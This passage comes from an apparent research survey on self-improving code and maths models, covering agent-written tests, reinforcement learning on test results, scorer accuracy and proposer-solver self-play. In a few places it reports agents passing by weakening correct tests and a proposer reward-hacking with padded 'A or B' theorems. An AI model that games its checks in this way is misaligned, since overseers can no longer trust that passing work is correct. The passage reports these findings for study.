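More recent systems try to repair or remove the bad tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the agent revise both the tests and the program after a failure, and suggests adding stronger tests after a success. The agent can therefore correct a wrong test, but it can also pass by weakening a correct one. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's agreement method to discard doubtful tests. This should catch isolated mistakes, but probably not a misunderstanding that affects most of the programs and tests.

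### Tests written by software agents

Unlike small Python problems, everyday programming requires an agent to find its way around a large project. A standard measure for this is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests then check the result. *TDFlow* (2025) gives its agents these tests from the start, which changes the task because the tests specify much of what a correct fix must do.

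Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 attempts at these issues under the usual rules. GPT-5.2 created test files for only 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. This comparison can't show whether tests help, because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore also changed the instructions for four models and ran them on the same issues again:

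| Model | New instruction | Issues solved, before and after | Change in text read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of issues in both conditions, but it gained 27 and lost 27, which suggests how much results vary between runs. A real loss is still possible for the models that stopped writing tests. For Kimi, the plausible range runs from a fall of 6.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.2.

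The experiment suggests that writing new test files adds little when agents can already run the project's existing tests and try out short pieces of code. It doesn't show that running code is useless, because every agent could still do so. Agents used the new files mainly to see what the code was doing. Claude Opus 4.5's test files contained about 20 statements per issue that printed a value and only about 5 that checked one. That resembles the "inputs only" method in the previous experiment and may explain why self-written tests did less harm here.

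### Why the gains do not accumulate

Self-checking can still produce large gains when the agent inspects its results carefully. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs an agent that does the work with an evaluator that opens the finished files and application records to check them. The system can rewrite the instructions for both over three rounds. On 600 office tasks, the underlying model succeeded 22.3% of the time with one attempt and 31.2% when a fixed evaluator chose the best of six. The full method, which also made six attempts, reached 37.0%. A comparison system that used the benchmark's own scores as feedback reached 42.6%, so better checking closed only part of the gap between self-evaluation and a reliable outside score.

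Lin and colleagues reset the instructions and the history before each task, so the system lost everything it had learned about the previous one. Repair in general does not improve the first draft of the next task, because the error messages and explanations were only text in the earlier conversation.

Reflexion stores its notes only for further attempts at the same task. It keeps one note for programming problems and up to three for other tasks. With these notes, it completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 attempts in a text-based simulation of household chores. One note recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, which helped on the next attempt in that room but would be useless in another. On a simulated shopping site, the notes didn't help even on the same task, and Shinn and colleagues ended the experiment after four attempts without improvement.

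To do better on new tasks, an agent has to keep something it can use beyond the current task, such as a change to its own program or weights.

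## Experiments in training on test results

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so the results of one task can help with the next. In the experiments below, people supply the problems and tests, and software does the scoring.

### One training step

Under the group-average rule from the first section, the model writes several programs for the same problem, often 8 or 16. Training then makes programs that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose the problem is the median function again, but the tests now include a list of even length, and two of the model's eight programs pass.

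| Approach | Programs | Score | Score minus average | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the middle of the unsorted list | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | 50% | 42% |
| Sort, then take the upper middle value | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 25% | 23% |
| Sort, and average the two middle values if the length is even | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 25% | 35% |

The calculation for the last column starts by adding up the differences for all the programs that took the same approach and multiplying the sum by a step size, here 0.2. For the correct approach, this gives 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.3, so its old probability is multiplied by e^0.3, or about 1.35. The results for the three approaches are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Real training takes much smaller steps and spreads the change over the model's choice of every fragment of text in the program.

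This rule can reinforce a correct approach only if the model produces it. An approach with a 1% probability per program has about an 8% chance of appearing among eight programs. If the probability were one in a million, the approach would almost never appear during training.

### From CodeRL to current models

Salesforce's CodeRL, an early system from 2022, gave the lowest score to programs that didn't compile, a slightly higher score to those that crashed, and a higher score still to those that ran but failed a test. Meta's RLEF (2024) trained models to repair their code after seeing some test results, and rewarded them for the final version. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to predict text, without first training it on worked solutions. This took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip), or 3.75% as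 much computation as the model's original training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI's experience suggests that more of this training can replace some human effort. Its first entrant for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, used hand-written strategies to choose among thousands of candidate programs. A later model, o3, did better without them. According to Khatri and colleagues, o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning computation as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

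One of the largest gains among the 2026 experiments came from writing complete video games, a much bigger task than a contest problem. In Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, a model with 14 billion parameters wrote the games from one-paragraph briefs. The method was rejection sampling, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning. The model wrote many projects, software kept the ones that launched without errors, and a fresh copy of the original model learned to imitate these along with 111 reference projects. On types of game absent from training, the share of projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds. A game can launch and still be bad, so Zhou and colleagues also used a model judge that played no part in training. By its count, projects that both launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100.

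### Does training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, and doesn't teach it to solve new kinds of problem. They compared models before and after training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one such run, in which a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems.

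| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 on held-out problems came in the first 150 training steps. After that, the model kept improving on the problems it was trained on, but very little of this improvement carried over to other problems.

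The pattern for code was similar. On one stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had missed. Yue and colleagues did raise performance at every k by training the small model on solutions written by a stronger one. That brings in outside information, so it doesn't help a model that has no stronger teacher.

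These results fit the theory of sharpening, in which training raises the probability of answers the model was already likely to give. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search, which is too large for a language model to start from random attempts as AlphaZero did, so the model stays close to answers its earlier training made likely. Their broader claim that the original model already contained *all* the trained model's solution paths is less secure, because the comparison of probabilities behind it used only two problems. The main pattern also had exceptions. On MATH500, an easier set of mathematics problems, several trained versions stayed slightly ahead of the original even with 256 attempts.

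One reply is that the training was too short. ProRL, a 2025 experiment by Nvidia researchers, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to a summary by Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the original.

Longer training may not be the main factor, though. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for just 200 steps, and coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, rose on some tests and fell on others. On most mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The choice of training problems also mattered, since training on mathematics alone and training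 on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems had opposite effects on coverage of CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

### What pass@k can and cannot settle

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts |
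| --- | --- |
| 12.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% |

Pass@256 mainly measures how many problems the model solves more often than about once in a few hundred attempts. A problem that the model solves 0.01% of the time will usually count as unsolved, so the test can't show that the model is unable to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, even random typing would find a solution. "Ability" in this dispute therefore always means the ability to solve a problem within some number of attempts.

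*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why pass@256 tends to fall. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which already gives an almost 100% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of answers the model gives to other problems. In the paper's experiment, between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

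Coverage can also fall while the model learns to solve new problems. If training makes 20 new problems solvable and 30 old ones unsolvable, coverage falls by 10. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked individual problems and found both gains and losses, with more losses. They then trained only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. The model would learn nothing from these under the group-average rule, but scoring each wrong answer as −1 can still make those answers less likely and others more likely. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests. The narrowing therefore depends at least partly on which problems the updates come from.

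*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can become able to solve new problems just by getting more reliable at steps it already knows. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so 256 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If training on shorter problems raises the rate to 90% per step, the chance of getting all 20 right rises to 12%, and a few dozen attempts will almost certainly produce a correct solution.

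Pass@k doesn't show how a model reached its answers either, so Cheng and colleagues sorted the original and trained models' answers to 240 questions by their main idea. In matched samples, the average number of different ideas per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an idea missing from the original's 16 answers to the same question. In one coding problem, all 16 original programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained programs used binary search, which is much faster. This doesn't prove that training created the idea, because an approach that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

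Studies of the models' internal activity also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as newly built. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach the opposite conclusion from a smaller model. Simple classifiers they trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training. But in the same experiment, the share of school mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, so training that mostly makes existing abilities more reliable can still slightly increase the range of problems a model can solve.

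The experiments suggest that training on test results mostly makes a model's existing methods more reliable, which can help it solve more of the problems it rarely solves. To improve, the model still has to succeed occasionally, or at least have some better answer to move towards. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they can't show how far the largest models can improve.

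### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues looked for a formula that could predict the results of a long training run from its early stages. They settled on an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- C is the computation used so far, in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed at that point.
- R0 is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the rate that the curve approaches but never reaches.
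- Cmid is the computation that produces half of the total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, a Cmid of 1,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 45% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 57.3% after 10,000 and 59.7% after 100,000. The last 90,000 GPU-hours add only 2.4 points. If B were 2, the model would reach 59.7% after 10,000 GPU-hours, but its ceiling would still be 60%.

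Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems to measure progress and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the rest. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. In a run that combined mathematics and code, each subject followed its own curve of the same shape. Estimates of A varied by about 0.02 across three repeats of a training run, so smaller differences between methods mean little.

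The fitted ceiling, A, applies only to one recipe, model and set of problems. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and problems. Longer answers, larger batches, and dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised A. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning computation. Other choices, such as how to normalise the scores, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Because A is a success rate on particular problems, easier problems would raise A without making the model any better.

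A good fit also doesn't prove that a run will level off, because the formula always levels off. Cheng and colleagues compared this curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both fitted the early part of their runs almost perfectly. When they extended training to nearly twice the computation, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. In 2026, Meta reported similar straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model. Such a line must eventually bend, since a success rate can't exceed 100%, but a short run may end long before the bend appears.

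Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give a clear example of a plateau caused by the training method. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems until more of the same training gained nothing. They then changed the task so that a second model criticized each attempt, the first model revised its answer, and training rewarded it if the final answer was correct. This also improved the model's first attempts, made without criticism. On problems that the untrained model had solved less than 20% of the time, its first-attempt success rate rose from 36.7% to 47.7%.

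The critic was trained using reference solutions, which people usually have to supply. When Wu and Raghunathan had the model criticise its own work instead, they still got most of the gain in first-attempt success, which rose from 23.7% to 29.8% across both problem sets, compared with 31.2% with the trained critic. Known correct answers still determined the reward, so this is consistent with the earlier finding that self-criticism fails without an external check.

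### When the score rises and then collapses

A model's performance can also collapse during training instead of reaching a plateau. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competitive programming problems, with a reward that depended only on whether its programs worked. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200.

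That was a single run, but shorter runs showed the same pattern. Lin trained models of two sizes in chains of ten 20-step campaigns, with each campaign starting where the last one ended. Lin repeated most chains with three to five random seeds. Scores typically peaked within a campaign and then dropped.

| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | Average success rate at the end of the chain | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
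| Basic reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5 |
| Basic, stopping each campaign soon after the expected peak | 22.2% | 3 |
| Group-average rule | 20.7% | 5 |
| Group-average rule with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

The group-average rule kept more of the gains from one campaign to the next, but performance still fell about 17 points from peak to end within a campaign, the same as with the basic method. Combining the rule with early stopping helped in two of three runs, but a sudden collapse in the third lowered the average. With so few runs, the ranking of the last three methods is uncertain.

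This is different from reward hacking, because the score itself fell. Lin attributes the collapse to training that first strengthens useful habits, then narrows the model around a few patterns until it loses its general ability to write code. That is plausible, but the experiments mostly show when the collapse happens, not why. A standard precaution, penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, didn't prevent the collapse. Saving earlier versions was more useful. When Lin resumed the 200-step run from its peak, the model reached 81% after 20 more steps, but a run resumed from step 150 ended at zero.

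Long training runs don't always collapse. Khatri and colleagues' longest run lasted 7,400 steps and kept improving, with a more carefully designed method and far more problems than Lin's. Lin used only 50 training problems per campaign, and his basic method didn't subtract the group's average score. Other long runs have needed intervention. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extended training caused a sudden drop in performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The researchers restored stability by replacing the earlier copy of the model that the penalty referred to and clearing the training algorithm's stored state. Software could apply a fixed rule for stopping or resetting, so a person wouldn't have to intervene every time, but in these experiments people noticed the problem and designed the remedy.

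### How accurate the tests have to be

Zhou and colleagues measured how much wrong programs in the training data harm a model. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 20.4% of held-out programming problems, then trained copies of it on sets of 1,300 programs that the model had written. The sets covered the same problems but contained different shares of correct programs.

| Share of training programs that were correct | Gain in success rate, percentage points | Gain if exactly proportional |
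| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. When a loop moves on to harder problems, a larger share of the programs that pass the same tests are wrong, as the formula for accepted work shows. On these figures, each round would therefore gain less even if the tests didn't change.

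Writing more programs per problem did not make up for loose scoring. With a strict scorer that required a program to pass every test, writing 32 programs per problem instead of 8 raised the success rate after training by 1.62 points. With a loose scorer that accepted programs passing at least half of the tests but not all, the extra programs had no clear effect. The strict scorer with 8 programs also beat the loose one with 32 by 1.78 points.

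The video-game experiment gave a more extreme example. Zhou and colleagues replaced the launch test with a check that only opened and closed each project. This check accepted 887 of 888 projects, although only 73 could launch cleanly. After a round of training on projects chosen this way, the model did no better than before.

In rejection sampling, false positives, meaning wrong programs that the scorer accepted, caused nearly all the harm. When a quarter of the accepted programs were wrong, the success rate fell by 1.58 points. When the scorer wrongly rejected three-quarters of the correct programs, the results hardly changed, as long as enough correct ones remained to fill the training set. This is because another correct program can take the place of a rejected one in the training data.

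In reinforcement learning, a rejected program gets a score of 0, so training makes the model less likely to write it. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of wrong rejections under the group-average rule by having the scorer reject a quarter of the correct programs. According to an accurate scorer, 60.8% of the programs the model wrote during training were correct, compared with 69.6% when the training scorer made no mistakes. Accuracy on held-out problems also appeared lower, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm. An overly strict test suite may therefore be nearly harmless for one training method and harmful for another.

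With strict tests, the gains built up over at least two rounds. In the first round, the model wrote at least one fully correct program for 527 of its 1,500 training problems. After training on those programs, it solved 660, so it had more solutions to train on in the second round. The other 840 problems still left room to improve, but people had written all 1,500, and a model that solved them all would need more problems from people or another source.

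## Experiments in which the model writes its own problems

In proposer-solver training, a model writes problems as the proposer and attempts each one several times as the solver. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems of a useful difficulty. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder problems to keep earning rewards, so it could serve the same purpose as the increasingly strong opponent in chess self-play.

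Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai tried an early version of this idea in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022). Their problems were programming puzzles, each a short Python function that returns `True` if the solver's answer is correct. For example, a function might check that a list contains three different positive numbers adding up to 10, and `[1,2,7]` would solve it. A language model wrote puzzles and solutions, the Python interpreter discarded the solutions that failed, and training on the rest more than doubled accuracy on test puzzles. Later systems added a reward for writing puzzles of a suitable difficulty, which this one lacked.

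### Why problems of middling difficulty pay best

Under the group-average rule, a problem changes the solver most when half the attempts succeed. If c of eight attempts succeed, the eight scores' distances from their average add up to 2c(8 − c)/8, which is largest when c is 4.

Two papers use the same idea to reward the proposer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the solver's success rate. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 1 − p, but gives no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

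| Solver's successes in eight attempts | Total difference from the average | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their target as moderate difficulty, but their formula pays most for the hardest problems that the solver ever solves. R-Zero's reward follows the size of the update more closely. Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for it. The distance between the current solver and the best one that training could reach, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at least

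p(1 − p) / (2β²)

where β sets how strongly training holds the solver near its starting point. This lower bound is highest at p = ½, so such problems guarantee the most room for improvement.

But a problem can meet the target of a 50% success rate without being worth solving. If a program prints a random 0 or 1, any prediction of its output is right half the time, and the solver learns nothing from it. So every system also needs a way to exclude bad problems and to decide which answers are correct.

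### Running the problems: Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero uses one model in both roles and a Python interpreter as the scorer. The proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter computes the output. The solver then does one of three tasks:

- It sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- It sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it.
- It sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that also has to work on hidden examples.

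For a correct median function, the solver might have to work out that `[1,2,3,4]` gives 2.5, find a list whose median is 2.5, or write the function from examples.

This design avoids the wrong expected outputs that spoil self-written tests. Even the faulty median function from the first section makes a valid problem, because the correct answer is whatever the function returns, even when that is not the median.

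The system accepts a program only if it runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output twice. Two matching runs are weak evidence that a program is deterministic, since one that prints a random 0 or 1 would match half the time.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a function that returns its input. They trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on human-written problems. Its average score across coding and mathematics rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The coding average rose by 5 points and the mathematics average by 15.2, from 23.9% to 39.1%, although this training used only coding problems.

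Some of the mathematics gain probably came from making ability the model already had easier to use. Another 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that had been trained to follow instructions scored 37.0% on the same tests.

Larger models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the 7-billion model and 13.2 for the 14-billion model. On the kinds of problem they had practised, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest had levelled off.

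Zhao and colleagues also tested how much training the proposer mattered, using a general 7-billion-parameter model. The full method raised the model's average score by 7.0 points. When they trained only the solver and prompted the current model for problems, the gain was 5.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on problems with verified answers, and learning to write better problems added only 1.4 points.

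### A majority vote instead of an answer key: R-Zero

R-Zero applies the method to mathematics without an outside scorer. It starts with two copies of a model, and each round works as follows:

1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer serves as the correct one. The proposer trains on the reward described above, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
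2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree with the most common one.
3. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other.

The solver's success rate here measures how often its own answers agree with each other. This is the sharpening described in the theory section, applied to a changing set of questions, and it can strengthen mistakes as well as correct answers.

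The method still worked for a while. After three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters had raised its average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.9%. It reached 45.0% with questions from an untrained proposer, so training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. Training the same model on human-labelled problems instead brought it to about 50.6%.

Huang and colleagues extended the process to a fourth round. They compared the usual version with one in which a single model played both roles. They used another model, Gemini, to estimate how many of the majority answers were correct.

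| Round | Majority answers correct, two models | Test average, two models | Majority answers correct, one model | Test average, one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

The majority answers, which the loop used for scoring, became less accurate partly because the questions got harder, as the designers intended. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

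Wrong answers don't fully explain the decline. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving in the third round, when less than half of its answer key was right, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its key was right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-written data also reduced the variety of the models' output. The comparison of one model with two suggests another cause, that a model has the same blind spots when it writes questions as when it answers them. Absolute Zero used one model successfully, perhaps because its interpreter supplied the answers.

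Scores levelled off just as early in a related experiment. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two mathematics models on answers the models had generated. By the third round, the smaller model's average had risen from 37.1% to 40.3% and the larger one's from 45.3% to 50.6%. Further rounds raised the averages little or lowered them.

### Bugs in real software: Self-play SWE-RL

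Short Python functions and contest questions leave out most of a software engineer's work. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* trains a single agent to insert and repair bugs in real repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. The agent specifies each bug through changes to the project's tests, so it makes repairs using tests rather than a written description.

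For example, the agent might delete the line that sorts the list in a median function and add a test with an unsorted list. The repaired code must pass that test. Starting from working code guarantees that a solution exists, which is hard to ensure when a model invents a programming task from scratch.

Training raised the agent's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Throughout training, the agent scored higher than a version trained on human data. Both benchmarks use problems written in ordinary language. The agent had not seen problems stated this way in its self-play training, so its skill carried over to a new format.

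Although people didn't have to describe the bugs or supply the commands that run the tests, they wrote the repositories, which contain years of decisions about what software should do. The method inherits those decisions, including the bad ones. If a project's median function already handled lists of even length wrongly, a test based on its behaviour could require the wrong result.

### A model that judges the problems: Self-Guided Self-Play

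In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier experiments and measured how many of a fixed set of 3,323 hard theorems it could prove in the proof checker Lean. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, has a solver, a proposer and a third role, the guide. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively to write Lean proofs.

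Each round has four steps:

1. For every target theorem that remains unsolved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide rates how relevant each new theorem is to its target and how clearly it is stated.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's rating.

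The proposer's reward, before rescaling, is

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 minus the solver's success rate, but falls to zero if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide gives 0 to 5 points for relevance, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complicated, the whole rating is zero. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 points for relevance, 1 for simplicity and 1 for no unnecessary assumptions. The reward is R_solve times the guide's rating, which is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5.

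A theorem's reward is its difficulty score multiplied by the guide's rating, so it earns nothing if either is zero. Only Lean checks whether proofs are correct, so a bad rating can waste the solver's time but can't cause it to train on a false proof.

#### How far the solver got

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version of the same model proved with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, and its total counts every theorem it proved at least once. But extra attempts alone don't explain the result, because the system also outperformed repeated sampling from the untrained model.

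Comparing self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. Reinforcement learning on the targets alone left 1,346 of them unsolved after 4 million generated proofs. Self-play made steady progress on those 1,346 and had solved almost 10% of them after 8 million proofs.

Bailey and colleagues also fitted each run with the kind of levelling-off curve used in the previous section. The projected ceiling for self-play was 67.1% of the targets, about 7% above that for reinforcement learning alone. The solver hadn't reached this ceiling after 8 million proofs. Even if it had proved every theorem that reinforcement learning alone did, its total would have been below 64%.

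These results measure progress on the training problems themselves. They are useful to someone who wants particular theorems proved, but they don't show how much the solver improved at unfamiliar mathematics.

#### What happened without the guide

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Change | Result | New theorems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Projected ceiling of 67.1% | Stayed about as long and complex as the targets |
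| No guide | Projected ceiling of 65.5%, and behind the full system throughout | More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B" |
| No training for the proposer | Better than reinforcement learning alone, but worse than both versions above | The solver soon learned the range of problems it was given |
| No guide, and no target shown to the proposer | No better than reinforcement learning alone | Difficult, but no help with the targets |

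Fewer than 10% of the original theorems had an "A or B" conclusion. Without the guide, conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. These theorems satisfied the difficulty reward, and more of them were usable for training than in the full system, but the solver learned less from them about the targets. This is reward hacking by the proposer, and it happened even though the solver's scorer, Lean, accepted only valid proofs throughout.

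The guide's benefit was fairly small. The two projected ceilings differ by 1.6 points, and refitting the main curve to random halves of its data moved the ceiling by about 1.1 points. The full system's lead throughout the run is better evidence of the benefit than the projection. Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more, since self-play without the target or the guide brought no gain.

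The solver's training method could also stop the proposer from learning. With CISPO, a method that uses group averages, the solver soon gave nearly the same answer every time it tried a given theorem. For most theorems, all eight attempts then succeeded or all eight failed, and the proposer gets no reward for either outcome. With CISPO, self-play did not improve the final result.

#### Human judgment in the guide's instructions

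The guide replaced a person during the main run, but people had shaped its instructions. Bailey and colleagues first did a long test run in which they read the generated problems, identified flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to give problems with those flaws lower scores. The main run then reused these human judgments of particular outputs automatically, like the fourth median test in the first section.

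Other models helped prepare the data. The targets came from a public collection of mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. One proving model removed easy theorems, and a second removed more easy ones and any it could disprove. GPT-5 mini then removed those it judged impossible, which reduced the remaining 5,000 to 3,323. The guide also trained on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model often failed to give its rating in a usable format.

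Bailey and colleagues kept the guide fixed, but they expect that harder problems will require a guide that learns which intermediate problems are useful. Training such a guide would need a reliable way to score it. They suggest rewarding it for problems that soon lead to a solved target, and Lean could verify that the target was solved.

### Why long runs stall or collapse

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated two safeguards that most systems combine: the gate that decides which problems enter the training set, and the reward for the solver's answers. In their main task, a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the output of Python programs that it had written itself. The gate admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver earned its reward either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts.

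They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy after training, given as a range where they tried more than one reward for the proposer.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
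| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% | 18–38% |

With the gate on, rewarding agreement among the solver's attempts worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. With it off, the Python runs filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, and every run collapsed. A solver rewarded for agreement can score perfectly by always giving the same answer, even a wrong one. Within about 200 steps, the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong.

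Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the problems matters more than refining the reward. Their Python results support this, but their results in the tiny language limit how far it generalizes. In that language, a solver rewarded for the true output stayed close to its original accuracy even without the gate that filters problems, because the language itself ruled out ambiguous ones.

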